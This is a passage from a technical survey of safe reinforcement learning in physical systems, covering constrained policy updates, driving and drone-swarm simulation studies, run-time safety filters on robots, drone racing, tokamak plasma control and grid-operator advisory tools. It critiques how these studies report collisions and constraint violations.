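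SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available within the permitted distance from the old policy. The share is 75% in the main experiments. To meet this requirement, it mixes the update that is best for reward with the one that is best for cost. If the first would raise the expected cost by 1 and the second would lower it by 2, the mixture must lower it by 1.5, which takes one sixth of the first and five sixths of the second. With exact updates and a finite number of states and actions, this process converges to the lowest achievable cost and to the best reward at that cost. The practical algorithm relies on estimates and has no such guarantee.

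The new method is the only one of the four that gets useful work done on all seven tasks. It still breaks a limit in about a third of episodes on both goal tasks, which strongly supports Wagner and colleagues' recommendation to pair it with safeguards at run time. One of their summary measures, "safe reward", can be misleading because it counts the reward of any violating episode as zero. A policy that earns negative rewards therefore improves its score by violating a limit.

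Looser budgets lead to worse results. When the budget was raised to 15 per episode, CPO's clean share fell from 99% to 54% on the car's circle task and from 99% to almost nothing on the swimmer task. Many published comparisons use a budget of 25.

### Imitation plus reinforcement learning

Driving simulators that start from recorded traffic are much closer to the real task. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) from Waymo and Google used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They compared four ways to train a driver:

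- behaviour cloning, which copies what the recorded driver did in each situation;
- closed-loop imitation, in which the policy drives in the simulator and learns to stay close to the recorded behaviour;
- RL alone;
- a combination of RL and behaviour cloning.

The combined method maximises the expected reward plus a weight times the log-probability of the recorded actions. Its safety reward is min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, with a similar term for the edge of the road. The recordings therefore guide the policy in familiar situations, and the reward guides it in situations the recordings cover poorly.

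A segment counts as a failure if the car collides or leaves the road. The team tested on about 1,200 segments from the hardest 1%, 19,000 from the hardest 10%, and 10,000 from the full range of driving. All four drivers below were trained on the hardest 10%.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, full range | Distance covered relative to the recorded driver, full range |
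|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Combination | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combination fails 38% less often than closed-loop imitation. Over the full range of segments it fails slightly more often, though the gap is within the variation between random seeds. It also covers 12% less distance than the recorded driver, which gives it less opportunity to hit things.

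Oddly, the combination fails more often on the full range of segments than on the hardest 1%. The hard segments come from a separate collection, so the two columns may differ in more than difficulty. A failure rate of 2.8% per ten seconds would mean about one failure every six minutes.

Many of those failures are artefacts of the simulator. The other vehicles replay their recorded movements whatever the car does, so if it brakes where the recorded driver did not, the vehicle behind drives into it. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each method by cause and found that this kind of collision accounted for 15 of the combination's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's. The combination's cautious driving seems to cause some of these collisions. But it also had 7 collisions after changing lanes, while closed-loop imitation had none.

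### Self-play

Replayed traffic can't respond to the car, so some researchers use self-play, in which every simulated driver runs the same policy and they all learn together. Gigaflow, published in 2025, trained this way for ten days on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. It drove more than 3 million kilometres per collision or departure from the road in simulated traffic where the same policy controlled every vehicle.

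Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to run a real car. Each driver in training gets its own random penalties for collisions, running red lights and so on, so careful and reckless drivers share the road. The better of their two networks gathered 57 years of driving experience in eight to ten days.

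Sisask and colleagues then tested their policy in Waymax, a simulator that starts from recorded Waymo traffic. The policy drove one car, and a simple rule-based model drove the rest. The policy collided in 2.2% of scenarios, compared with the 0.43% reported for Gigaflow. Replaying the recorded human drivers gives a collision rate of 0.61%, so the test registers some collisions even for drives that people completed in reality. In a fifth of the failures they examined, another vehicle had appeared in front of the car or inside it.

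Gigaflow collided far more often per kilometre in the short scenarios than in its own traffic. Its collision rate of 0.43% is one collision in about 230 scenarios. Even if each scenario lasted 20 seconds at 100 km/h, it would have collided about once every 130 kilometres, compared with once every 3 million in its own traffic. Faulty scenarios explain part of the gap, and the difference in traffic probably explains much of the rest.

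The Tartu policy, trained among copies of itself, learned to coordinate with other cars without learning the right-of-way rule. In 63 constructed encounters between a car on a main road and one behind a stop line, there were no collisions. But the car with priority gave way in 59% of them, and hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome only once. This coordination works in Tartu's simulator, where the other car follows the same policy, but a human on the main road expects the other car to wait.

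The policy handled pedestrians, who follow fixed paths in this simulator, less well. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it drove across in front of them 15% of the time.

The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes drove cars around it through the oncoming lane. This behaviour accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations that the team reviewed in CARLA, another simulator. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently. The behaviour shows one way penalties can fail, and both of these driving studies rely on penalties alone to enforce limits. Lu and colleagues name explicit safety constraints as future work.

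Training also covered only some road conditions. The team gave each car a hidden coefficient of friction between 0.7 and 1.3. This range includes dry asphalt but is far above the value for packed snow, around 0.3, so training left out the snowy roads of an Estonian winter.

### The other road users

Many driving tests use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) for the surrounding traffic. It sets a car's acceleration to

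a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²],

where v is its speed, v₀ the speed it would like, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap it wants. The constant a is its maximum acceleration, and δ sets how quickly it eases off near v₀. With δ = 4, a car at half its desired speed and with twice the gap it wants accelerates at 0.69a. If the gap shrinks to s*, it brakes gently. The model follows its lane and reacts to the vehicle in front, but it doesn't make room for a car that is trying to merge.

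This simple driver can change which planner scores highest. *nuPlan-R* (2025) tests planners, the programs that choose a car's path, both in IDM traffic and in traffic driven by a network that imitates people. In IDM traffic, a replay of the original human driving scores 76 out of 100 and a rule-based planner called PDM scores 92. In the learned traffic, the replay scores 94 and PDM 91. PDM cannot change lanes, so its large lead over ordinary human driving in IDM traffic shows that the test is measuring something other than good driving. The replay is at a disadvantage whenever the traffic departs from the recording, because it cannot adapt, and the learned traffic may favour drivers who resemble the people it imitates.

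Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, varied the traffic more systematically. They picked the 1,000 most interactive scenarios from a large Waymo dataset and another 1,000 at random. A planner scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, its score depends on comfort and lane keeping.

| Planner | Interactive: IDM traffic | Interactive: self-play traffic | Interactive: replayed traffic | Random: IDM traffic | Random: self-play traffic | Random: replayed traffic |
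|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM (rules) | 24 | 29 | 21 | 64 | 67 | 57 |
| Self-play policy | 47 | 60 | 39 | 59 | 64 | 53 |
| PDM with the policy in reserve | 48 | 59 | 42 | 66 | 71 | 61 |

The self-play policy does best against copies of itself, which Distelzweig and colleagues interpret as overfitting to its training partners. But PDM also does better in self-play traffic, by a similar proportion on the interactive scenarios, so self-play traffic may just be easier to drive in.

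Collisions are stronger evidence. The policy caused almost none in its own traffic throughout training. In IDM traffic it caused about ten times as many, and the number did not steadily decrease over 100 billion training steps. Someone who tested the policy only in its own traffic would conclude that it had nearly solved the problem.

The hybrid in the last row reverses the usual roles in a safety filter. PDM drives by default, and the learned policy takes over only when each of PDM's 15 candidate paths would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. The software then simulates the policy's top-ranked actions for one second and picks the best. The hybrid scores highest or within a point of the highest in every column, but nothing guarantees that the action it picks from the policy is safe.

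Reactive traffic also changes how much RL appears to help. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), RL on recorded data improved a planner's scores over imitation when the surrounding cars reacted, but not consistently when they replayed a recording. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), which uses RL to train a planner that revises its own plans, also improved more over its baseline in reactive traffic. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), training a prediction model against reactive traffic cut collisions by up to 27% on one dataset and up to 80% on a denser one. Such reductions depend on the test traffic as well as the method, so a planner's result on one benchmark predicts little about its result on another.

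Newer systems are designed to make self-play traffic more realistic. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards drivers for behaving as a model trained on human data would predict. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists move by the same steering equations as its cars, and gives each type of road user its own dynamics, rewards and goals. A real pedestrian can stop within a step or turn on the spot, and a policy trained only with car-like pedestrians has no experience of this.

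### Swarms that rely on local observations

A central computer that steers every drone is a single point of failure. In decentralised control, each drone runs its own copy of the policy and uses only what it can sense or receive from nearby: its position and velocity, its goal, and the relative positions and velocities of its neighbours.

In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained control policies for drone swarms in a simulator with realistic flight physics. The drones learned to fly in tight formations, break up to let a moving obstacle through and re-form, and chase a target together. The team later flew the policies on small real quadrotors.

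An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, but the number of a drone's neighbours changes constantly. *Nearest-Neighbor-based Collision Avoidance for Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) handles this by considering only the nearest few, and its policy trains in 30 minutes on two desktop computers. However, the nearest drone may not be the most dangerous one. If a drone tracks only two neighbours, and both are flying alongside it a metre away, it will ignore a third coming head-on from eight metres. At 10 metres per second each, the two drones approaching each other need about six metres between them to stop, so the first has about a tenth of a second to detect the third.

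Graph neural networks avoid the cut-off. The same small network processes each neighbour within sensing range, the results are combined into a fixed-length list, and a final network turns that list into an output. The same weights can therefore handle three neighbours or thirty.

### Adding drones after training

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) uses such a network to learn a control barrier function for swarms. Each drone computes the function's value, h, from its own neighbourhood. The researchers prove that one such function can keep a swarm of any size safe, so engineers could in principle train with a few drones and fly with many.

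A drone's h also changes when its neighbours move, so the condition on its action depends on what the other drones do at the same moment, and the drone can't check it from its own action alone. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), an earlier version of the method, deals with this by training the barrier function together with a decentralised controller. The controller is meant to choose actions that satisfy the condition when every drone uses it.

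The theorem assumes a function that meets the condition, but training only produces a network that approximates such a function in the situations it samples. A larger swarm is safe to the extent that its neighbourhoods resemble those in the samples, which depends mainly on density. If the number of drones rises from 8 to 64 in the same space, each has nine times as many others around it, and the number of pairs rises from 28 to 2,016. If the space grows in proportion, each drone sees about as many neighbours as before, so there is less reason to expect worse behaviour. Even then, a crowded crossing point can produce a cluster that never occurred in training.

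The collision rate per drone can also hide an increase in collisions across the whole swarm. Suppose each drone has a 0.1% chance per flight of colliding with another, regardless of the size of the swarm. A swarm of 8 would average one collision every 250 flights, and a swarm of 1,000 would average one every two flights, but a plot of the rate per drone would be flat, which looks like perfect scaling. To judge a claim that a policy scales, a reader needs the number and density of drones in both training and testing, and the collision rate for the whole swarm.

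### Comparing cars with drones

Collision rates from driving and drone studies can't be compared. A driving study typically reports the share of short scenarios with a collision, and sometimes counts only collisions the planner caused. The scenarios are often chosen for difficulty. A swarm study may count collisions per drone or per flight. A driving score may also include leaving the road or missing the goal, and open sky has no equivalent of a lane or a right of way.

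The studies can be compared on how they treat other participants, which is an easier problem for drone swarms than for cars. One operator can install the same policy on every drone, so the traffic in self-play training can closely match the traffic in use. The near-absence of collisions among copies of one policy is therefore relevant evidence for swarms, as long as every drone works and no other aircraft enters the area. Cars will always share the road with drivers that their designers did not train, so the results to rely on are those against unfamiliar traffic, which were about ten times worse in the tests by Distelzweig and colleagues.

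## Laboratory tests on real hardware

A learned controller that respected a limit in simulation can break it on a real machine in the laboratory because of a slow motor, a lost radio message or the airflow from a nearby drone. The number of violations counted also depends on which limits the team checks and how much the machine relies on external sensing and computing.

### A barrier-function filter on an arm and a humanoid

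Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, tested a run-time barrier filter on a seven-joint Kinova Gen3 arm and a 19-joint Unitree H1 humanoid. The filter corrects joint accelerations to enforce constraints on joint position, speed, torque and the distance between the robot's own parts.

The arm ran a publicly available policy, trained without safety limits. It first moved back and forth ten times between two points 200 mm apart, a task that did not require the filter to intervene. Statistical tests found no loss of accuracy beyond a tolerance of half a millimetre. The team then started the arm from a posture that was not included in the policy's training. Every joint stayed within its limits when the filter was on, but without it a joint went past its limit and the built-in protection shut the arm down.

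The humanoid was harder. Its walking policy had already been trained with limits on joint position and torque. The team ran the policy for about a minute without the filter and about a minute with each of two versions of the filter. One version stays close to the policy's torques, and the other to the accelerations those torques would cause. The table gives violations per second on the real robot, summed over all joints.

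| Limit | Policy alone | Filter that follows torque | Filter that follows acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The main result is a 92% reduction in violations, from 10.04 per second to 0.80. Almost all of the reduction is in torque violations, and clipping the motor commands would also have kept torque within limits. Joint speed is a better test of the filter. One version of the filter removed about a quarter of the joint-speed violations, and the other had more of them than the policy alone, but a minute of walking is too short to conclude much from that difference.

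Neither version had any violations in simulation. The team attributes those on the real robot to differences between the computed and real acceleration. To keep a joint's speed v below v_max, the filter limits its acceleration to λ(v_max − v), where λ is a constant. If the real acceleration can exceed the computed one by up to δ, the speed can exceed the limit by up to δ/λ. With λ = 20 per second, for example, an error of 10 rad/s² allows an excess of 0.5 rad/s.

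In a simulator that uses the filter's own model, δ is close to zero. The official model of the H1 robot had its weight wrong by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the total. Muraccioli and colleagues corrected much of this error and added an estimator for unexpected forces, but the estimator lags, and every footfall changes the forces abruptly.

The filter has no condition for balance either. In 200 simulated trials with fast walking commands on flat ground, it prevented every joint and collision violation, but the robot still fell after a median of about three seconds. Without the filter, the robot stayed up about as long under the same policy when the team let it continue after violations. The filter protects the robot's joints, but a fall would be the larger concern for a person standing nearby.

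### A probabilistic guarantee on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put the safeguard into training instead. In each round, PPO proposes a direction ξ in which to change the network's weights. The training software accepts the proposal if

αV + gᵀξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where V is the estimated amount by which the policy exceeds its safety limit, g is the gradient of V with respect to the weights, and α and β are positive constants. If the proposal fails, the software takes the nearest direction that passes. A policy with room to spare (V below zero) may use up some of that room in an update, while a policy over its limit has to improve.

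With high probability, the excess provably stays below a bound throughout training. The bound shrinks as each update uses more simulated runs and its estimates become less biased.

The team aimed for at least a 90% probability that the humanoid would stay in its safe set throughout a ten-second episode, and at least 95% for the drone. Training directly on whether an episode was safe tended to stall, so they used a cost at each step instead.

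The trained policies then ran without further training on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone. The humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the floor when squatting, and its base and head below 0.2 metres when crawling. The new policies respected these limits, while ordinary PPO broke them. The drone had to stay at least 0.1 metres from obstacles and from the edge of its arena, and it dodged two obstacles that approached it. These tests are demonstrations, as the experiments section reports neither the number of hardware runs nor a violation rate for either machine. The rates it plots come from training in simulation.

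Mestres and colleagues state that their experiments did not meet some of the theory's assumptions, including those on the number of runs per update and the size of the updates. They also have no tight bounds on the bias of their estimates, and they call the resulting guarantees loose.

The theorem requires far more simulation than the team used. The drone's network has at least 131,000 weights, and training took about 4,000 updates. If no component of the gradient estimate exceeds 1, the accepted error is 0.1, and the guarantee must hold for the whole of training with 95% probability, the theorem requires over 600 million simulated episodes for each update. The team used 8,192 parallel simulations, each running for about a quarter of a second per update.

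Discounting causes another problem. With γ = 0.99 and 100 decisions per second, a violation at the end of a ten-second flight counts about 1/23,000 as much as one at the start. At these settings, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 115 on the probability of a violation, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The drone may well be safe most of the time, but the only evidence for that is the simulated violation rate and a few flights.

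### Drone swarms in the laboratory

In 2021 Batra and colleagues flew up to eight Crazyflie drones using a neural network with about 1,000 weights, small enough to run on the drones' own processors. A Vicon motion-capture system supplied positions and velocities 100 times a second. In one test, two teams of four flew through each other to swap places. The drones reached 4 metres per second, compared with 1 for a conventional planner that the team ran on the same task. They also bumped into each other and the ground. This would count as a failure in most published swarm tests, but these drones are so light that they could steady themselves and fly on. The team does not report how many collisions occurred.

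Later teams reported how many runs succeeded. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the learned barrier function GCBF+, had six Crazyflie drones swap places across a circle 32 times without a collision. Eight more runs with large obstacles also succeeded. In a further test, the drones kept a safe distance from an obstacle that a person carried at random among them.

*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) presents Def-MARL, an RL method that requires zero safety violations instead of setting a budget for them. In 16 runs, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor, and in nine runs, seven drones had to do so. In another 16 runs, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without getting too close to it. Def-MARL had no safety failures in any run, even though a run failed as soon as one drone entered another's safety radius, which is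 larger than the drone itself.

The same study tested model predictive control. When each drone planned for itself, all drones stayed safe in only seven of the 16 target-watching runs. A central planner was safe in all 16 but sometimes got stuck, and it lost sight of the target for more than twice as long as Def-MARL did. The comparison is informative but somewhat unfair to predictive control, because the drones that planned for themselves assumed that their neighbours would keep a constant velocity.

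Conventional software can do much better than that. In *SwarmNxt* (2026), six larger drones with a predictive planner swapped places across a circle and flew for about two hours in total without a collision, despite communication delays and some lost messages. The planner gave each drone a safety radius of 0.45 metres to allow for tracking errors. Learning is evidently not necessary for safe crossings at this scale, but it may offer faster flight or better cooperation.

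### What the outside help hides

In the tests of GCBF+ and Def-MARL, the drones got their positions from base stations around the room. A laptop ran every drone's policy 50 times a second and sent the results by radio. It gave each policy only information that its drone could have obtained locally, but took that information from accurate shared measurements. The GCBF+ drones had no laser scanners, so the laptop also calculated what a scanner would have measured. These flights are good evidence about motors, airflow and radio delays, but provide almost none about whether a drone can detect its neighbours by itself.

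Two other teams did without part of this help. The six Crazyflies in *LEARN* (2025) carried small distance sensors and flew in a warehouse and outdoors. A single drone flew reliably through gaps as narrow as 0.2 metres, about twice its width. In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026), five drones used lidar (laser ranging) and exchanged no messages. They stayed above the minimum separation in every reported experiment, indoors and outdoors, including in wind and changing light.

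### Flying without the filter

For a large swarm, a central safety filter is a form of outside help, since it needs every drone's position and intended action. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) train a policy with such a filter and then remove the filter. For 20 robots, the filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, while the trained policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot.

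A standard RL policy trained with the filter collided in 98% of simulated episodes when the filter was switched off, because its training had never included the results of its own bad proposals. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore train the policy only on the actions that the filter let through. They also construct situations just short of a collision, compute the filter's action in each, and train the policy to copy it.

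They prove that if the policy's commands never violate the filter's barrier condition by more than ν, the robots can cross their safety margin by at most ν/α, where α is the constant in that condition. With ν = 0.1 metres per second and α = 2 per second, that is 5 centimetres, however long the flight lasts. A margin of more than 5 centimetres would then rule out collisions. However, the theorem assumes that robots can change velocity instantly, which drones can't.

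In simulation, policies that used only local observations had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, while policies that used observations of the whole scene had collisions in up to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. The team then flew up to five Crazyflies at once without a filter.

### Drone racing

Racing drones fly near the limits of their motors, which makes the trade-off between speed and safety especially clear. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich presented Swift, an RL system that raced three human champions using only the drone's onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. It won 15 of 25 races. Eight of its ten losses followed a collision with the opponent or a gate, and in the other two it was slower.

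In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced up to four drones at once at up to 22 metres per second. They trained the policy in simulation against earlier versions of itself and against policies trained in other ways, including some that ignored their opponents. The human pilot was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. Each race had three laps with 21 gates in total. The table gives the average share of the race a drone completed before it crashed or finished.

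| Race | Number of races | Learned drones | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two learned drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Three learned drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Four learned drones | 3 | 91% | – |
| One learned drone against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53% |
| Three learned drones against Schaepper | 4 | 92% | 58% |

A drone flown by the learned policy won all nine races against Schaepper. Neither he nor the policy ever crashed when flying alone, so competition made his flying riskier. Geles and colleagues attribute this to increasingly aggressive attempts to catch up. But motion capture also gave the policy the position and velocity of every competitor, including those behind it, while Schaepper had only the view from his drone's camera.

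Average completion makes the crashes look rarer than they were. In the races between four learned drones, the 12 starters missed 23 gates in total. One drone can miss at most 21, so at least two of the 12 crashed. The measure also doesn't count contacts that both drones survive, such as a mid-air touch in one duel with Schaepper.

The safer policy was only slightly slower. In 64,000 simulated races, a policy trained without opponents averaged 4.93 seconds per lap but failed to finish most races. The policy trained against varied opponents averaged 4.96 seconds and finished more often than any other policy. The widely quoted halving of collisions also comes from simulation. With eight drones on the track, twice the number used in training, the completion rate fell to 56%.

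Geles and colleagues conclude that robots will learn to share space safely through demanding interaction with others rather than through isolated safety constraints. Their results support the value of varied opponents but don't justify leaving out the constraints, because a crash rate of at least one in six among four copies of the best policy would be unacceptable almost anywhere outside racing.

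In *On Your Own* (2025), an autonomous drone lapped 1.27% faster on average than a champion pilot on a track with tracking equipment, but it was 3.65% slower than the fastest human in an arena without it. The drone crashed four times and the champion twice. Three of the drone's crashes were collisions with the champion, who recovered from two of them. The team sees this as a sign that humans are more adaptable.

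*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), written by one of the competing teams, describes a race between eight autonomous drones that lacked dedicated collision avoidance. They flew in two groups of four. Two drones crashed in the first group, and none finished in the second. The team came second in the first group by relying on the drones' different speeds to keep them apart. Its system used planning, so the result shows the danger of racing without collision avoidance more than any weakness of RL.

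The reward affects how well a racing policy transfers from simulation to real drones. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), policies rewarded only for winning transferred more reliably than policies rewarded for progress along the track, although both used the same simulator and drones. This is consistent with the general problem that detailed rewards give a policy more ways to exploit details of the simulator.

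### Electrical test rigs

Trying an untested controller on a feeder that supplies houses is risky, so engineers use hardware-in-the-loop rigs, which combine real equipment with a simulated grid. In the simpler kind, the controller runs on its own processor, and a fast computer calculates the grid's response and sends back the voltages as signals. In the other kind, a real inverter is connected to a power amplifier. The amplifier reproduces the simulated voltage at that point on the feeder, and the simulator receives the inverter's measured current.

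A test rig with real hardware can reveal a slow processor, noisy measurements, or an inverter that limits its current in a way the designers did not expect. The lines, the houses and usually all the other inverters are still simulated, so any errors in their data carry over into the test.

The inverter's voltage settles only if its response k is below 2/X. If the simulated feeder has X = 0.04, a controller with k = 40 passes the test on the rig. But if the real feeder has X = 0.06, the limit is only 33, so each step multiplies the voltage error by −1.4 and the voltage swings more and more widely. The test misses this because X comes from a file, even though the inverter on the rig may be real. The rig's amplifier also adds a small delay, which can make a sound controller look unstable.

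Testing on a motor bench avoids the problem of the simulated grid, because the whole controlled system is physically present. Maximilian Schenke, Barnabas Haucke-Korber and Oliver Wallscheid (2023) trained an RL controller directly on a real electric motor. A safeguard overrode switching actions predicted to cause too much current, and a separate computer did the learning because the motor's controller has to choose its next action within a tiny fraction of a second. This usefully demonstrates learning on real electrical equipment, but the test involved only one motor, whereas many inverters affect the same voltages on a feeder.

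### Fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils hold a very hot plasma away from the walls. The tall, narrow plasma shapes that work best for fusion are unstable, so a controller must constantly adjust the coils. If control fails, the plasma can collapse within milliseconds. This collapse, called a disruption, releases heat and produces strong magnetic forces that can damage the vessel.

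In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, used RL to control the plasma in the TCV tokamak. They trained the policy entirely in a simulator, where episodes ended when the plasma or the coils left their operating limits. On the real machine, a conventional controller created the plasma, then handed over to the policy, which set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. The policy held the plasma in several different shapes, and once held two separate plasmas in the vessel at the same time.

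Jaemin Seo and colleagues (2024) gave their policy less direct control on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. The policy adjusted the power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma to avoid tearing, an instability that often leads to disruptions. A neural network estimated the likelihood of tearing a moment ahead. The policy earned more reward for higher plasma pressure, but only while that estimate stayed below a threshold. The estimate stayed below the threshold in the experiments, even under conditions that favour tearing.

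The limit in that experiment came from another network's prediction, so the policy could keep within it and still lose the plasma if the prediction was wrong. Degrave's policy was trained with limits, but there was no proof that it would respect them on the machine. Both teams could accept this because a disruption in an existing research tokamak usually does little harm beyond ending the experiment in progress. ITER, the much larger tokamak under construction in France, should eventually carry a plasma current of 15 million amperes, over ten times TCV's maximum. The plasma's magnetic energy grows with the square of the current, so a disruption in ITER would release well over a hundred times as much magnetic energy as one in TCV.

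## Learned controllers in working power and energy systems

A mistake on a working grid can cut off thousands of customers, so companies that run power and energy systems have given learned controllers limited authority. Some controllers calculate actions but do not carry them out. Others advise an operator or change the set points that conventional controllers follow, and a few drive fans and valves directly.

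### The control centre in Jiangsu

*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang et al., 2019) describes Grid Mind, a voltage controller from GEIRI North America, a Californian institute sponsored by the State Grid Corporation of China. Grid Mind was designed to suggest generator voltages, which human operators would verify before applying. On a simulated 14-bus grid, it usually cleared violations in one or two rounds, even with one of four lines out. In the final test of 10,000 cases, the reward dropped sharply once because the algorithm still took a random action about once every thousand decisions. With a decision every five minutes, that would mean a random change to generator voltages about every three and a half days.

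In *Grid Mind*, Shi and Wang (2019) planned for their system to assist operators in the medium term and eventually become the core of automated grid operation. They left cases with scarce reactive power to later work, although voltage control matters most there.

In November 2019 the developers installed a prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company, part of State Grid. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, report results for the city of Zhangjiagang, whose grid has 45 substations and about 100 lines. The prototype worked in a five-minute cycle:

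1. The energy management system, the software through which operators monitor and control the grid, supplied a snapshot of voltages and power flows.
2. The policy calculated a voltage set point for each of five power plants, which have 12 generators between them.
3. A power-flow program calculated the resulting voltages, line flows and losses.

The policy had to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 p.u. and lines within their ratings, while cutting losses by at least 0.5%. Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots, 1,019 of them with voltage violations. The policy's settings eliminated the violations in 1,014 of these and reduced them in the other five. Average losses fell by 3.6%.

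Diao and colleagues almost certainly computed the controller's commands on real snapshots without sending them to the generators, although their paper never says so. They write that the controller adjusted the set points every five minutes, which sounds like live control, but they calculated the results with a power-flow program and call the work "numerical simulations". They also mention a separate pilot, still under way, that would apply learned voltage control in a closed loop by switching capacitors and reactors in a small zone.

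The results are good evidence that the software could keep up with a control centre's data, but weaker evidence about the policy's effect on the grid, because the same program was used to train and evaluate the policy.

Six weeks of data at five-minute intervals should contain 12,096 snapshots, but about 40% are missing, and the paper does not explain why. The team trained only on snapshots that the power-flow program could solve. If the team also left the unsolved snapshots out of its count, the missing data may include some of the moments when the grid was most stressed.

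The team apparently pooled three copies of every snapshot, shuffled them and set aside 20% for testing. Each snapshot in the test set therefore had a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one identical copy in the training set, so performance on this test is weak evidence of performance under new conditions. Even without the copies, snapshots taken five minutes apart may be nearly identical.

A more basic flaw is that the published reward formula favors leaving a small voltage violation in place when clearing it would raise losses by 2%. A grid with one bus at 1.08 p.u. scores close to zero, while a grid with no violations but 2% higher losses scores −100. This conflict probably arose rarely in Zhangjiagang, since most corrections also reduced losses, but a grid under stress may have no correction that both clears the violation and reduces losses.

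A later paper, *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025), describes a similar prototype in a provincial control centre in East China. The prototype was trained on roughly two thirds of about 9,000 snapshots and cleared every voltage violation in the rest within two rounds. A second test used 51,891 snapshots from January to July 2020. The policy brought five heavily used transmission corridors below 90% of their limits by changing the output of up to 150 generators, each by no more than 5%.

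The paper claims better performance than existing approaches, but it tested the learned controller on snapshots of problems that remained after the province's existing automatic voltage control had acted. A fair comparison would also have let the existing system or an optimal power flow calculation try to fix those remaining problems. The tests used recorded snapshots in grid software, so they appear to be calculations like those in Jiangsu.

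### Advice to grid operators

European operators have also worked on learned systems that advise control-room staff. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained a policy to suggest switching actions. Viebahn worked for TenneT, which operates the Dutch transmission grid and part of the German one. After training on a single well-chosen scenario, the policy kept a simulated 14-bus grid running for a week in 965 of 1,000 scenarios. This is impressive for so little training, but 35 failures in 1,000 weeks would mean a grid failure about every 29 weeks.

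The programme of a September 2026 conference in Berlin lists a demonstration by Jendrian (2026) of a tool that proposes switching actions after a fault. The tool represents individual breakers, which the New England study removed from its model. It also rules out invalid switching actions and includes N-1 security checks in training. These features bring it closer to control-room practice, but the demonstration uses SimBench, a standard test network, rather than a working grid.

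Staff at RTE, National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz helped write the RL2Grid benchmark. Marchesini and colleagues write in it that existing RL methods struggle with the hard physical limits and long time horizons of real systems. None of these three projects describes operators using RL advice on a live grid.

*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) cites GridOptions, a tool for managing real-world congestion a day ahead by switching. Such a tool can search or optimise over a list of switching actions without a policy trained by reward, so its use in a control room would not by itself be evidence for RL.

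### Advice to operators of coal plants

The clearest case of operators following a learned controller's advice comes from coal-fired power stations. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) report installing their system, DeepThermal, at four Chinese plants: Nanning, Langfang, Shanxi Xingneng and Xinzhou Guangyu. Each plant blows powdered coal and air into a furnace, and the operator adjusts dozens of valves to burn the coal completely without wasting heat. DeepThermal displays a recommended value beneath each control's current value and marks large differences in red and medium ones in yellow. The operator decides whether to make the change.

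The team could not experiment on a working furnace, so they used offline RL, which learns from stored records:

1. They collected one to two years of records from over 800 sensors, at intervals of 20 to 30 seconds, which gave one to two million records per plant.
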